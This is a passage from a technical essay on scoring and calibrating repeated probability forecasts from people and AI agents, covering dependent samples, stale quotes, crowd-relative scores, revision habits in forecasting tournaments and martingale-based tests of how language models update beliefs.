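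Small effective samples also raise the expected calibration error. A calibrated agent's signed gaps average out to zero, but this measure uses absolute values, so chance gaps in different groups can't cancel. A calibrated agent that quotes 70% once on each of 1,000 unrelated questions will show an average gap of about one point. If it instead makes the same 1,000 quotes on only ten of those questions, a hundred on each, the average gap is about 11 points.

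### Evidence from markets and football

In Le's Kalshi data, standard errors that allowed for correlation between trades on the same event were about 50 times as large as those that treated every trade as independent. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, roughly 2,500 trades carried as much information as one independent trade.

One of Le's findings is that political prices were further from the truth in large trades than in single-contract trades. The calibration slopes differed by 0.53, and the uncertainty depended heavily on what Le treated as independent:

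| Unit treated as independent | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Trade | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Contract | 0.14 to 1.32 |
| Event, which may include several contracts | 0.12 to 1.80 |

The difference stays above zero throughout, but the widest interval is almost four times as wide as the narrowest. Contracts on the same event belong in the same group because their outcomes are linked. For example, if one candidate wins an election, the others lose. An agent's questions on whether a law will pass by June and by September are also linked.

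A football study found a much smaller loss of information, but for a different task. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, simulated a simplified form of American football in which they knew each team's true chance of winning. They fitted machine-learning models to 4,101 games with 56 plays each. The models were about as accurate as if they had learned from 56% as many plays, each from a separate game. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%.

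These percentages apply to fitting a model, not to checking calibration. Plays from the same game are useful for fitting, even though they share a result, because they cover different combinations of score, time and field position. They add much less to a check on existing forecasts. With 56 quotes per game and r at 0.9, the design-effect formula gives an effective sample size of 2% of the number of quotes.

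### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for dependence is to *resample* whole questions. The analyst draws questions at random from the record, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, keeping the entire path of each one. The analyst then recomputes the calibration error, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a study of an AI system's calibration, did this with 2,000 decisions from 400 cases, resampling the cases 10,000 times and keeping the five decisions on each case together.

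Resampling doesn't change the estimate itself, so it can't correct a diluted error. It also needs a fair number of questions. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) had only four and described its intervals as "descriptive and fragile". Four questions allow just 35 different resamples, four of which contain only one question, repeated four times. Resampling by group isn't always enough either. In the football simulation, intervals meant to contain the true win probability 90% of the time did so 60% of the time when Brill and colleagues resampled plays, and 71% when they resampled games. Those intervals were for a fitted model's predictions, but the shortfall is a reason not to take the stated coverage for granted.

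If questions are linked, the analyst should resample whole events. This widens the intervals, and the analyst has to decide which questions belong together. Sometimes no clean grouping exists. Basketball games share teams, for example, so Pipping-Gamón and Wyner resampled the teams in each season and weighted each game by how often its two teams were drawn. A similar problem arises when an agent answers many questions about the same few companies or countries.

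Another option is to give each question the same total weight, so that long or frequently updated questions don't dominate. The drawback is the bias against honest forecasters on questions that can end early. Dividing a question's weight equally among its quotes can cause a bias even on fixed-date questions. Suppose an agent quotes 50%, then issues one more quote after good news but three more after bad news. The 50% quote gets a weight of ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. If the two kinds of news are equally common, and the event happens 80% of the time after good news and 20% after bad, the honest 50% quotes appear to come true 60% of the time.

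The analyst can also keep one random quote per question, so that each outcome appears only once. If the questions are unrelated, the ordinary formulas for independent data then apply. This discards nearly all the quotes but may lose little information about overall calibration. In the ACE example with r at 0.9, the effective sample size falls only from 84 to 76. The loss is greater when r is lower. The result depends on which quotes are drawn, unless the analyst repeats the draw and averages the results. Drawing from the issued quotes also brings back the bias of dividing by their number, which the analyst can avoid by picking a random moment before the scheduled close and taking the quote standing at that moment. The method is a poor choice for training a model to correct the agent's probabilities, since Brill and colleagues got much less accurate models when they kept only one play per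 game.

Finally, the analyst can take one snapshot of the standing quote each day, so that an agent gains no extra weight by requoting every hour. Gebele and Matthes used one price per market per day to limit the dependence between successive prices. The interval can be shorter for faster events. ESPN's feed had a median of 466 updates per basketball game, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner reduced each game to 20 evenly spaced points when they drew calibration curves. Snapshots miss movements between the chosen times, and the result describes the quotes standing at those times rather than the quotes the agent issued. Much of the dependence also remains, because 118 daily snapshots of one question still share one outcome. Gebele and Matthes also grouped the prices by market when calculating standard errors.

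## Comparing forecasters who revise at different rates

Alice and Bob both forecast an election that is 100 days away. Alice issues a new forecast every day, and Bob issues one every 25 days. Alice will probably get the better time-weighted score, but that doesn't prove she has better judgement, because some of Bob's worst daily scores may come when his forecast is three weeks old.

Suppose the two forecasters have equally good judgement, so they give the same number whenever they issue a quote at the same time. At the start of the campaign, a new quote has an expected Brier score of 0.25. As polls come in, the expected score of a new quote falls by 0.002 a day, reaching 0.05 by election day. Bob's day-25 quote has an expected score of 0.20 and keeps that score until he replaces it on day 50, when a new quote has an expected score of 0.15.

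At any moment, then, a forecaster's expected score is worse than that of a new quote by 0.002 times the age of the standing quote in days. Over the whole question, the cost is 0.002 times the average age:

| Quotes in 100 days | Average age of standing quote | Expected time-weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 (every hour) | half an hour | 0.150 |
| 100 (Alice) | half a day | 0.151 |
| 5 | 10 days | 0.170 |
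| 4 (Bob) | 12.5 days | 0.175 |
| 2 | 25 days | 0.200 |
| 1 | 50 days | 0.250 |

Whether Alice deserves her lead depends on what the score is for. Anyone who looks up a forecast on a random day is better off with hers, and keeping up with the polls is part of a forecaster's job. But an employer choosing between them might care more about how good each new forecast is. The time-weighted score doesn't show whether a forecaster has poor judgement or just little time. If Bob updates rarely because nobody pays him to do more, a salary could close the gap.

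The problem is worse when one of the forecasters is a machine. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied members of the Good Judgment Project, whose questions stayed open for 110 days on average. The typical member of the main sample issued 2.0 quotes per question, and superforecasters issued 5.1. An AI agent that updated every hour would issue about 2,600 over 110 days. In the table, a machine that updates hourly and has exactly the same judgement as a person scores 0.150, while a person who issues two quotes scores 0.200. The machine would still score better if each of its quotes were 0.03 worse than the person's would have been at the same moment.

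Most of this advantage comes from how slowly the person updates, since updating hourly instead of daily gains only 0.001 here. Hourly updates would matter more on questions where important news breaks suddenly.

### Comparing quotes made at the same time

The most direct remedy is to compare the two forecasters only when both have just made a forecast. Bob makes forecasts on days 0, 25, 50 and 75, with expected scores of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Alice's forecasts at those times have the same expected scores, so both average 0.175 and the comparison correctly shows a tie. It also correctly ranks the weaker machine, at 0.23, below the person, at 0.20. Comparing them on every day when both have a standing forecast would not help, because Bob's old forecasts would still count.

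Treating quotes from the same day as simultaneous can bias the comparison. Suppose Alice quotes every morning, and Bob quotes in the afternoon, but only after good news for the candidate. If the analyst keeps the days on which both quoted, Alice's morning quotes count only when good news followed, so they will look too low. It is safer to score both forecasters at the moment Bob quotes, using Alice's most recent earlier quote. Both weights are then known in advance, and Alice can't copy Bob's number. Bob still has a few hours' more news than Alice, but if she were a machine that quoted hourly, his advantage would be at most an hour.

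Matching discards most of the record. A person who forecasts twice on each question supplies only two comparisons per question, and both depend on the same outcome. Matching also lets the slower forecaster determine when the two are compared. If Bob forecasts only when he has studied the latest polls, the comparison measures how good he is after studying them and leaves out the weeks in which he missed important news.

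An organiser can avoid that selection effect by asking everyone for a new forecast on dates fixed in advance. The forecasts must be new, because scoring old ones on those dates would reintroduce the effect.

A site could also close part of the gap without more work from Bob. On a question about whether something will happen by a deadline, the right forecast usually falls as days pass and nothing happens. The site could let Bob specify that decline when he makes his quote, so he wouldn't have to return every week to enter it.

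Another approach is to estimate each person's skill with statistical methods that allow for when each forecast was made. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) did this in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, using data from a later US government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. On questions lasting at least 12 weeks, average accuracy improved steadily as resolution approached. The methods included *item response models*, which exam designers use to allow for some questions being harder than others. The resulting estimates measured skill better than those from simpler methods that ignore timing.

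Applying such a model to Alice and Bob would compare each quote with what is normal at that stage of a campaign and show no difference between the two forecasters. However, Himmelstein and colleagues measured timing relative to resolution. On questions that can end early, that would introduce hindsight, so it would be safer to measure the time left until the scheduled close.

### Comparing each forecaster with the crowd

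Many forecasting sites score people against the other participants. Metaculus calls its version the *Peer score*. At each moment, it takes the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question, and multiplies it by 100. The scores of all participants on a question add up to zero. Good Judgment Open's software uses a similar method based on the Brier score:

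relative score = (1/T) × sum over days with a standing quote of (forecaster's Brier score − crowd's median Brier score),

where T is the number of days the question was open. Negative scores are better than the crowd's.

These scores adjust for some days being easier to forecast than others, so a person who starts forecasting in the last week, when everyone is nearly certain, gains little by it. But the scores don't correct for stale quotes. Alice and Bob both have a standing quote every day, so the analyst subtracts the same crowd score from each, and the gap between them stays at 0.024.

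An AI forecaster can beat the crowd just by updating more often. If the people in the crowd forecast twice per question, an AI with the same judgement that updates hourly will be 0.05 ahead on average. Metaculus says its community forecast usually has a positive Peer score partly because it "updates more often", and also because it is less noisy and less biased than most individuals.

In a 2020 note, Schuler and colleagues object to how the Good Judgment Open score treats people who are wrong. In their example, four people forecast an event that happens on day 3. The scores below use the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

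| Quote | Starts on | Relative score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | day 1 | −0.25 |
| 75% | day 2 | −0.125 |
| 25% | day 2 | +0.125 |
| 25% | day 1 | +0.25 |

The forecaster who gives 25% from day 1 ranks last. Schuler and colleagues think the one who gives 25% only on day 2 should rank last instead, because that forecaster had more information and still got it wrong. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill. But the first forecaster would have misled a reader who relied on these forecasts for two days, and the second for only one, so the existing ranking makes sense as a measure of usefulness.

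### Filling in the days before the first quote

Forecasters who seldom revise also often start late. For each day before a person's first forecast, the Good Judgment Project filled in the average score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group. The *mean daily Brier score* is the person's average over all days, including those filled in.

This removes most of the benefit of waiting for easy days, but Schuler and colleagues (2025) point out that late starters still gain. The group's average improves as news arrives, so people who wait are credited with other people's progress. They can also choose to forecast only when they expect to beat the group. Suppose someone expects to score 0.04 worse than the group in the first half of a question and 0.04 better in the second half. Forecasting throughout would give that person the group's average score, while waiting until halfway would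 give a score 0.02 better.

Assigning each missing day a score of 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, removes this incentive because an honest forecaster never expects to score worse than 0.25.

Filling in missing days with the group's average Brier score causes a further problem when the group includes AI agents that update hourly. The agents lower the average, so a person who starts late gets credit for some of their accuracy. Analysts who use this method should average people and machines separately, or fill in missing days for both with 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question.

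None of these substitutes helps Bob, who quoted on the first day, because they fill in only the days before a forecaster's first quote and leave the old quotes after it unchanged.

### Coverage and hidden periods

Metaculus has also encouraged early forecasts by measuring *coverage*, the share of a question's life during which a forecaster had a standing quote. In its tournaments before March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money was proportional to

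e^score × coverage,

where the score compared the forecaster with the community forecast. Someone who covered half of the tournament got half as much as someone with the same score and full coverage. The current system adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, counting zero for skipped questions, and pays prizes in proportion to the square of the total. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast early and to answer every question.

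Coverage doesn't distinguish a maintained forecast from a neglected one. A person who forecasts once when the question opens and never returns has 100% coverage, as does an agent that updates every hour. A coverage requirement can still make a comparison fairer by excluding forecasters who start late.

Metaculus can discourage forecasters from copying the community forecast by giving extra weight to the period before revealing it. If this hidden period counts for 50% of coverage, a forecaster who skips it can reach at most 50% coverage, however short the period was. This matters more for machines than for people, because a machine could easily copy the community forecast every hour and so keep its forecast current and accurate without any judgement of its own.

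Also, if the analyst scores everyone when a hidden period ends, no quote can be older than that period. In the election example, with a three-day period, staleness worsens the score by at most 0.006, compared with 0.05 when quotes are 25 days old on average.

### Giving later errors more weight

Schuler and colleagues (2025) propose several versions of the rising weights described earlier. The weight for day t can be t itself, its square root, an S-shaped curve that rises halfway through the question, or the exponential e^t. They divide each weight by the sum of the weights over all the days the question was open.

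Those weights are known in advance only if the length of the question is. On a question that can end early, the sum depends on when the event happens. In the two-day example, where the honest day-1 forecast is 40%, a question that ends on day 1 gives its only quote a weight of 1. With weights rising in proportion to t, a question that lasts both days gives the day-1 quote a weight of 1/3. The average weight of a day-1 quote is therefore 2/3 if the event happens and 1/3 if it doesn't. An agent gets its best expected score by doubling its odds:

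| Weight of day t | Best day-1 report when the honest forecast is 40% |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Square root of t | 53% |
| t | 57% |
| e^t | 61% |

The rising weights make the distortion worse because they reduce the day-1 quote's share when the question continues. Schuler and colleagues prove that their scores are strictly proper, but the result fails when the outcome affects the number of days. Score truncation, with the sum taken over all scheduled days, would fix this by keeping the day-1 quote's weight at 1/3.

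The problem affects the tournament data that they analysed, because some ACE questions closed as soon as the event occurred.

Schuler and colleagues also consider setting the weights afterwards, based on how much the forecasts disagreed each day, how many newspaper reports appeared, or how often people searched for the topic. They prefer to set the weights beforehand, because forecasters need to know what the score rewards. Another reason to avoid weighting by newspaper reports is that coverage tends to surge when an event is about to happen, so forecasts would get more weight on questions where the event happened.

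Even when properly fixed, rising weights don't separate how recently a forecaster revised from how good their judgement is. They may widen the gap between Alice's and Bob's scores if most of the news arrives late in the campaign, when an old forecast is most out of date.

### Do people who update more forecast better?

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions over two years of the ACE tournament. The number of quotes per question had a correlation of −0.49 with the Brier score, so people who updated more were more accurate. This was the strongest correlation of any variable they measured. Working in a team had a correlation of −0.30, and the best of the intelligence tests −0.23. (The book *Superforecasting* says that commitment to updating and self-improvement is about three times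 as good a predictor as intelligence, but AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence, could find no data behind the figure.)

The link disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, and it grew stronger when they looked only at the last. We would expect this if frequent updaters start with ordinary judgement and then collect more news.

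Atanasov and colleagues studied revision more closely, using four years of forecasts on 481 questions from 515 people who had forecast alone and revised on at least ten questions. They separated three habits: how often a person revised, how far the forecast moved each time, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They split each person's questions in half at random, measured the habits on one half and used them to predict accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

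People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. The model predicts a Brier score of 0.36 for a typical untrained forecaster, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The predicted score is 0.33 for someone who issued 2.8 quotes per question and 0.39 for someone who issued 1.1. Revision size mattered about as much, with a predicted score of 0.33 for someone whose revisions averaged 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone whose revisions averaged 31. Re-entering the same number was linked to slightly worse accuracy.

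Atanasov and colleagues also divided the forecasters into four groups at the median of each habit and split their scores into parts, again on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Revisions | Brier score (lower is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
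| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The best and worst groups differ by 0.140, of which discrimination accounts for 0.119 and miscalibration for only 0.021. People who revised rarely were mainly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and were not badly calibrated. An analyst who compared an AI that revises often with people who revise rarely on calibration alone would therefore miss most of this kind of difference.

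### Why updating may not be the cause

Revising often and revising in small steps seem to be linked to accuracy for different reasons. An increase of one standard deviation in revision frequency was associated with no improvement in people's first forecasts, but an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations in their last ones. Smaller revisions were associated with an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations in first forecasts and 0.04 in last ones.

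Some forecasters may make smaller revisions largely because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. Suppose two people end at 95% on an event that happens. One began at 80% and the other at 30%, so they moved 15 and 65 points in total. The first person moved less because their first forecast was already nearly right.

To test whether smaller revisions would help, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's forecasts with every revision shrunk or enlarged. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% worsened the final forecasts' Brier scores by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by about 0.3%. The researchers warn against simply telling forecasters to make small revisions.

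Frequent updaters may have been more accurate for reasons other than the updating itself. They logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness, any of which could make a person more accurate. The scores were also averaged over days, so keeping a forecast current improved a person's score even if their judgement was no better.

Some of the frequent updaters' advantage could come from lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached, which requires no news. Timing mattered for 92% of the questions, and 73% both depended on timing and ended with no change, so this habit could have improved accuracy on those. Frequent updaters also did better on the remaining questions, where the link was almost as strong, with a coefficient of −0.045 compared with −0.053. But that test included only 165 people, and updating habits explained just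 3% of the variation in accuracy, so it is weak evidence against this explanation.

Frequent updaters may also have made better individual quotes. When Atanasov and colleagues controlled for each quote's position in the path and the time elapsed on the question, frequent updaters were still 0.11 standard deviations more accurate. Time elapsed mattered far more, with accuracy improving by 0.73 standard deviations from the start of a question to its end.

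The tournament randomised who received training, but not how people updated. About half the participants took a course of about an hour on base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Their revisions were 12% smaller than those of untrained participants, and they updated about 15% more often, though the difference in frequency could be chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions account for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy (95% interval 9% to 55%) and more frequent revisions for 17% (−2% to 35%). These estimates assume that training didn't change anything else that affected both updating and accuracy. That is doubtful, because a course on base rates should improve first quotes, which would make later revisions smaller. A direct test would randomly assign people to update daily or monthly, then compare new quotes from both groups on the same dates.

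The 2025 study by Schuler and colleagues partly supports the earlier findings. Larger revisions were associated with lower accuracy under every scoring rule tested. Whether revision frequency was linked to accuracy depended on the rule, and any link was very small. The study analysed scores on individual questions, which reflect more luck than a person's average score and so produce weaker links. Its data came from the same tournament as the earlier work, so it checks the scoring method but is not an independent replication.

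Extending the finding to machines that update every hour would be risky. Among 175 superforecasters, who already updated often, the link between frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker and not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that as updates become more frequent, further ones may help less or even do harm, because a forecaster may start reacting to irrelevant news. The penalty for re-entering the same number may not carry over to machines either. A person who does so may be failing to reconsider, whereas an agent may have read a day's news and found nothing that should change its forecast.

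## Testing the revisions themselves

An agent can be calibrated on every date and still revise its forecasts badly. Suppose it forecasts 100 events with fixed dates, and 50 of the events will happen. On Monday it reads a report on each event, and each report has an 80% chance of being right. It forecasts 80% for 50 events, 40 of which happen, and 20% for the other 50, 10 of which happen. Overnight a software fault deletes its notes. On Tuesday it knows only the base rate, so it forecasts 50% for all 100 events.

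Monday's and Tuesday's quotes are each calibrated, and a calibration curve that combines them looks perfect. Yet anyone who knew about the fault and saw an 80% quote on Monday could have predicted that it would fall by 30 points on Tuesday, and would have done better to keep using Monday's quote.

The average Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, which does show that something went wrong. An agent that retains what it has learned never expects its score on the same questions to get worse. In a real record, though, news usually improves the score at the same time and can hide the loss.

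### Calibration of a whole path

Wilkinson and Ferro define a property for paths that is stricter than ordinary calibration, *sequence calibration* (their own term is auto-calibration). Each quote must equal the chance of the event given that quote and all the earlier quotes on the same question:

p_t = P(event | p₁, p₂, …, p_t).

Tuesday's quotes fail this requirement. Events whose quotes moved from 80% to 50% happen 80% of the time, and those whose quotes moved from 20% to 50% happen 20% of the time.

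Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a path is sequence-calibrated exactly when the quotes, followed by the outcome as 1 or 0, form a martingale. The argument runs in both directions:

1. Suppose the path is sequence-calibrated. Tomorrow's quote will be the chance of the event given today's history and one more quote. Averaging over the quotes that could come tomorrow gives the chance of the event given today's history alone, which is today's quote. The last quote equals the average outcome for the same reason.
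2. Suppose the quotes and the outcome form a martingale. The last quote then equals the average outcome given the whole path. The quote before it equals the average of the last quote, and therefore the average outcome given the shorter path. Repeating this step leads back to the first quote.

To pass, an agent must make the best use of some body of information in each forecast, and that body must never shrink. That information doesn't have to include everything available to the agent. The agent can therefore pass while ignoring the news, but it will fail if it reads the news and then forgets it.

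When questions can resolve early, a test for predictable revisions has to count each resolution as a move to 0% or 100%. In the two-day example, an honest agent quotes 40% on day 1 and 25% on day 2 if the event hasn't happened. An analyst who compares only pairs of quotes will see a 15-point fall every time and may wrongly conclude that the revisions are predictable. But 20 of the 100 questions resolve "yes" on day 1, so their next value is 100%. With those included, the average next value is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%, which matches the day 1 quote. If the agent instead leaves its quote at 40% on day 2, the average next value is 52%, and the mismatch shows that the quote is stale.

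Tests of revisions have two practical advantages over calibration curves. An analyst can run them on fixed-date questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Each question also provides more information, because a coherent agent's revisions are uncorrelated with one another, unlike the errors in its quoted probabilities. Revisions on different questions can still be correlated if the same news affects those questions.

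### Predictable revisions

Wilkinson and Ferro trace the idea to the economist William Nordhaus, who in 1987 studied repeated forecasts of a single number. Nordhaus called such forecasts weakly efficient if each was unbiased and took account of all the earlier ones. Revisions to weakly efficient forecasts therefore average zero and are uncorrelated.

Nordhaus also discussed forecasters' tendency to smooth their revisions. Suppose new evidence justifies a move from 50% to 70%, but an agent avoids large changes and closes only half the remaining gap each day. It forecasts 60%, then 65%, then 67.5%. In this pattern, called *underreaction*, each rise predicts another. In *overreaction*, the agent jumps to 90% and then slips back to 70%, so a rise predicts a fall. Plotting each revision against the previous one should reveal either pattern.

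According to Wilkinson and Ferro, turning these checks into a formal test requires further assumptions about the revisions. They offer a test that doesn't, by treating each quote as a forecast of the next one. For a yes/no question it works like this:

1. Take two consecutive quotes, such as 80% and then 50%, and draw an artificial outcome from the later one. Here it is "yes" half the time.
2. Turn that outcome into a number between 0 and 1 using the earlier quote. For a quote of 80%, "no" becomes a random number between 0 and 0.2, and "yes" becomes a random number between 0.2 and 1.
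3. Do the same for every consecutive pair, and use the real outcome after the last quote.
4. Check whether the numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

For a coherent agent, an 80% quote leads to an artificial "no" 20% of the time, so 20% of the numbers from such quotes land in the bottom fifth of the range, as they should. In the example of the deleted notes, an 80% quote leads to "no" half the time, so half the numbers land there. The 20% quotes likewise put too many numbers in the top fifth. Across Monday's and Tuesday's quotes, about 31% of the numbers fall in each of those fifths, instead of 20%.

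The test also works for forecasts of quantities, where it can reveal errors that Nordhaus's checks miss. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster revises its central estimate correctly but always overstates how much the quantity could still change. The revisions to the central estimate average zero and are uncorrelated, yet the stated probabilities are wrong. For yes/no questions, the method replaces a precise probability with a random "yes" or "no", which discards detail and means that two analysts can get different results from the same record.

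The test can also miss disagreement between forecasts that aren't adjacent. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three successive forecasts in which each adjacent pair passes the test, but the first and third don't agree. An analyst should therefore repeat the test on a subset of the forecasts, such as every fifth one. Wilkinson and Ferro also suggest checking that each number is independent of the earlier forecasts, which is a stronger requirement.

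### Movement and uncertainty

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test from the economists Augenblick and Rabin. It compares how far the quotes moved with how much their uncertainty fell. *Movement* is the sum of the squared revisions. The *uncertainty* of a quote p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent agent, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

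The proof takes one revision at a time. Let p be the current quote and p′ the next one, and write E for the average over everything that could happen next. A coherent agent has E[p′] = p, so

expected movement = E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²,

expected reduction = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p².

The two are equal for every revision, and therefore for the whole path. The result holds for any kind of evidence. (Akke and colleagues add up the squares over all possible answers, which doubles both sides for a yes/no question.)

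Suppose an agent forecasts 50%, then 80%, then 60%, and the event then happens, so the final value is 100%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.29, while the uncertainty fell from 0.25 to zero. The difference, 0.04, is the *excess movement*, which might suggest the agent overreacted when it went to 80%.

One path can't show that, because the equality holds only on average. A perfectly coherent agent could have produced the same path. Suppose that its 80% quote is equally likely to be followed by certainty or by a drop to 60%, and that the event happens 60% of the time after the drop. The possible paths are then:

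| Path after the rise to 80% | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 80%, 100% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 50%, 80%, 60%, 100% | 30% | 0.29 |
| 50%, 80%, 60%, 0% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.25 |

The average equals the reduction in uncertainty, although none of the three paths does, so an analyst needs many questions before the average excess is informative.

Over many questions, positive excess movement suggests overreaction and negative excess suggests underreaction. In the deleted-notes example, the fall to 50% adds 0.09 of movement and the final step to the outcome adds 0.25. The total is 0.34, more than double the 0.16 of uncertainty that Monday's quotes left. An underreacting agent at 50% might learn the answer for certain but move only to 75%, then reach 100% a day later. Its movement is 0.125, half the 0.25 reduction in uncertainty.

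Grilo's analysis of Metaculus forecasts did not reject the martingale property. This is reassuring but doesn't show that the forecasts were coherent on every question, because overreaction on some questions can cancel underreaction on others.

### Random variation between answers

A language model may answer 60% on one run and 65% on the next with the same evidence. This *sampling noise* inflates movement because each revision includes the random errors in both the old and new quotes. If the errors are independent, with standard deviation σ, they add 2σ² to the expected movement of each revision. They barely change the measured reduction in uncertainty, because they affect the first and last quotes in the same way.

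Noise of 5 percentage points adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the measured movement at each revision. Over 30 revisions this adds up to 0.15, while the most uncertainty a question can lose is 0.25. A sensible agent that starts at 50% would therefore show movement of about 0.40 instead of 0.25 and appear to overreact badly. An agent that answers afresh every hour for 110 days would accumulate about 13 from noise alone.

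Whether to correct for noise depends on the purpose. Noise harms people who act on the agent's quotes, and a quote that is too high by chance does tend to fall next time. But an analyst who wants to know whether the agent weighs evidence correctly needs to remove the noise first.

The simplest correction is to ask the model several times on the same evidence and average the answers. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the extra movement to a tenth, or 0.015 over 30 revisions. If that is too expensive, the analyst can repeat the question on a sample of dates, estimate σ² from the spread of the answers, and subtract 2σ² per revision from the measured movement.

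Akke and colleagues estimate the noise without repeated answers. A quote that is too high by chance makes the revision before it too large and the revision after it too small. The product of two consecutive revisions therefore averages −σ² for a coherent agent, and multiplying that average by −2 gives the amount to subtract. They tested this on 300 simulated runs of an ideal reasoner with added noise, where the true excess movement is zero. The average estimate was 0.024 before the correction and −0.001 after it.

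Overreaction also makes consecutive revisions reverse, so this method removes some of it along with the noise. Any excess movement that remains after the correction is therefore stronger evidence of overreaction. The method also assumes that the errors are independent, but an agent that reads its previous forecast before answering may repeat the same error, which adds less movement than a new error would.

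### When language models reason without new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts which way it will move. They fitted the line

revision = a + M × starting belief,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs drift back towards the middle. In the example of the deleted notes, the score is −1.

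The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some had no special instructions, and others were told to question or defend their views. A separate model read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

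With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. A score of 0.037 means that when a belief is 40 points higher, the next revision is about 1.5 points higher on average, and these differences can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Using debate instead of step-by-step reasoning largely removed the pattern on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

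Higher entrenchment scores went with worse accuracy on forecasting questions. He et al. report that a setup with an entrenchment score of zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is the score for always saying 50%, while a setup with an entrenchment score of 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The setups used different combinations of models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. They did not find a convincing link for the conference papers.

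The way He and colleagues measured beliefs leaves some doubt about their main result. The judge model received all the steps at once, with instructions to rate each using only that step and the earlier ones. If later steps influenced its early ratings anyway, the score would be artificially positive. Suppose the reasoning really moves from 50% to 80% on some questions and from 50% to 20% on others, but the later steps lead the judge to rate the starting beliefs as 55% and 45%. Higher starting ratings would then go with upward revisions. Other judge models and two people mostly agreed with the judge, but that doesn't rule out this error if they also saw the whole trace. Asking the model being tested for a probability before it writes the next step would avoid the problem.

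These revisions also happened within a single stretch of reasoning, with no search for new evidence. A forecasting agent could cling to its earlier view while it reasons and still update properly on the next day's news.

### When new evidence arrives

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) presented EvolveCast, a benchmark that compares how a model and the Metaculus community revise their forecasts after news. To find news, they treated new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 news items on 203 yes/no questions. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date, then was shown the headline and made another as of the article's date.

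The models often disagreed with the crowd even about which way to revise a forecast. When six models stated their confidence in words, they matched the crowd's direction ("up", "down" or "no change") between 22% and 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, one model's agreement rose from 34% to almost 49%, so it seems to have understood the news better than its probabilities suggested. Adding all the earlier headlines made the two larger reasoning models worse.

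Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models mostly revise too cautiously, but parts of the design could exaggerate that caution. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so a revision of five percentage points might not register. The crowd could draw on everything published since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw one headline. The test with accumulated headlines partly addresses this second concern, and the extra headlines didn't help. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current agents. The crowd can also underreact or overreact, so it is only a reference point.

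Akke and colleagues found the opposite tendency in five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best candidate in datasets of chemical reactions, proteins and other materials. They chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again, usually for ten rounds. After each round, a judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought it was that each option, such as a particular solvent, was part of the best candidate. The analysis covers 1,350 runs on six datasets.

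Akke and colleagues applied both the movement test and the Martingale Score, after correcting each for noise. Noise pushes the score down, because an error that makes a starting belief too high also makes the next revision too low. For a coherent reasoner the expected score is not zero but

−σ² / (V + σ²),

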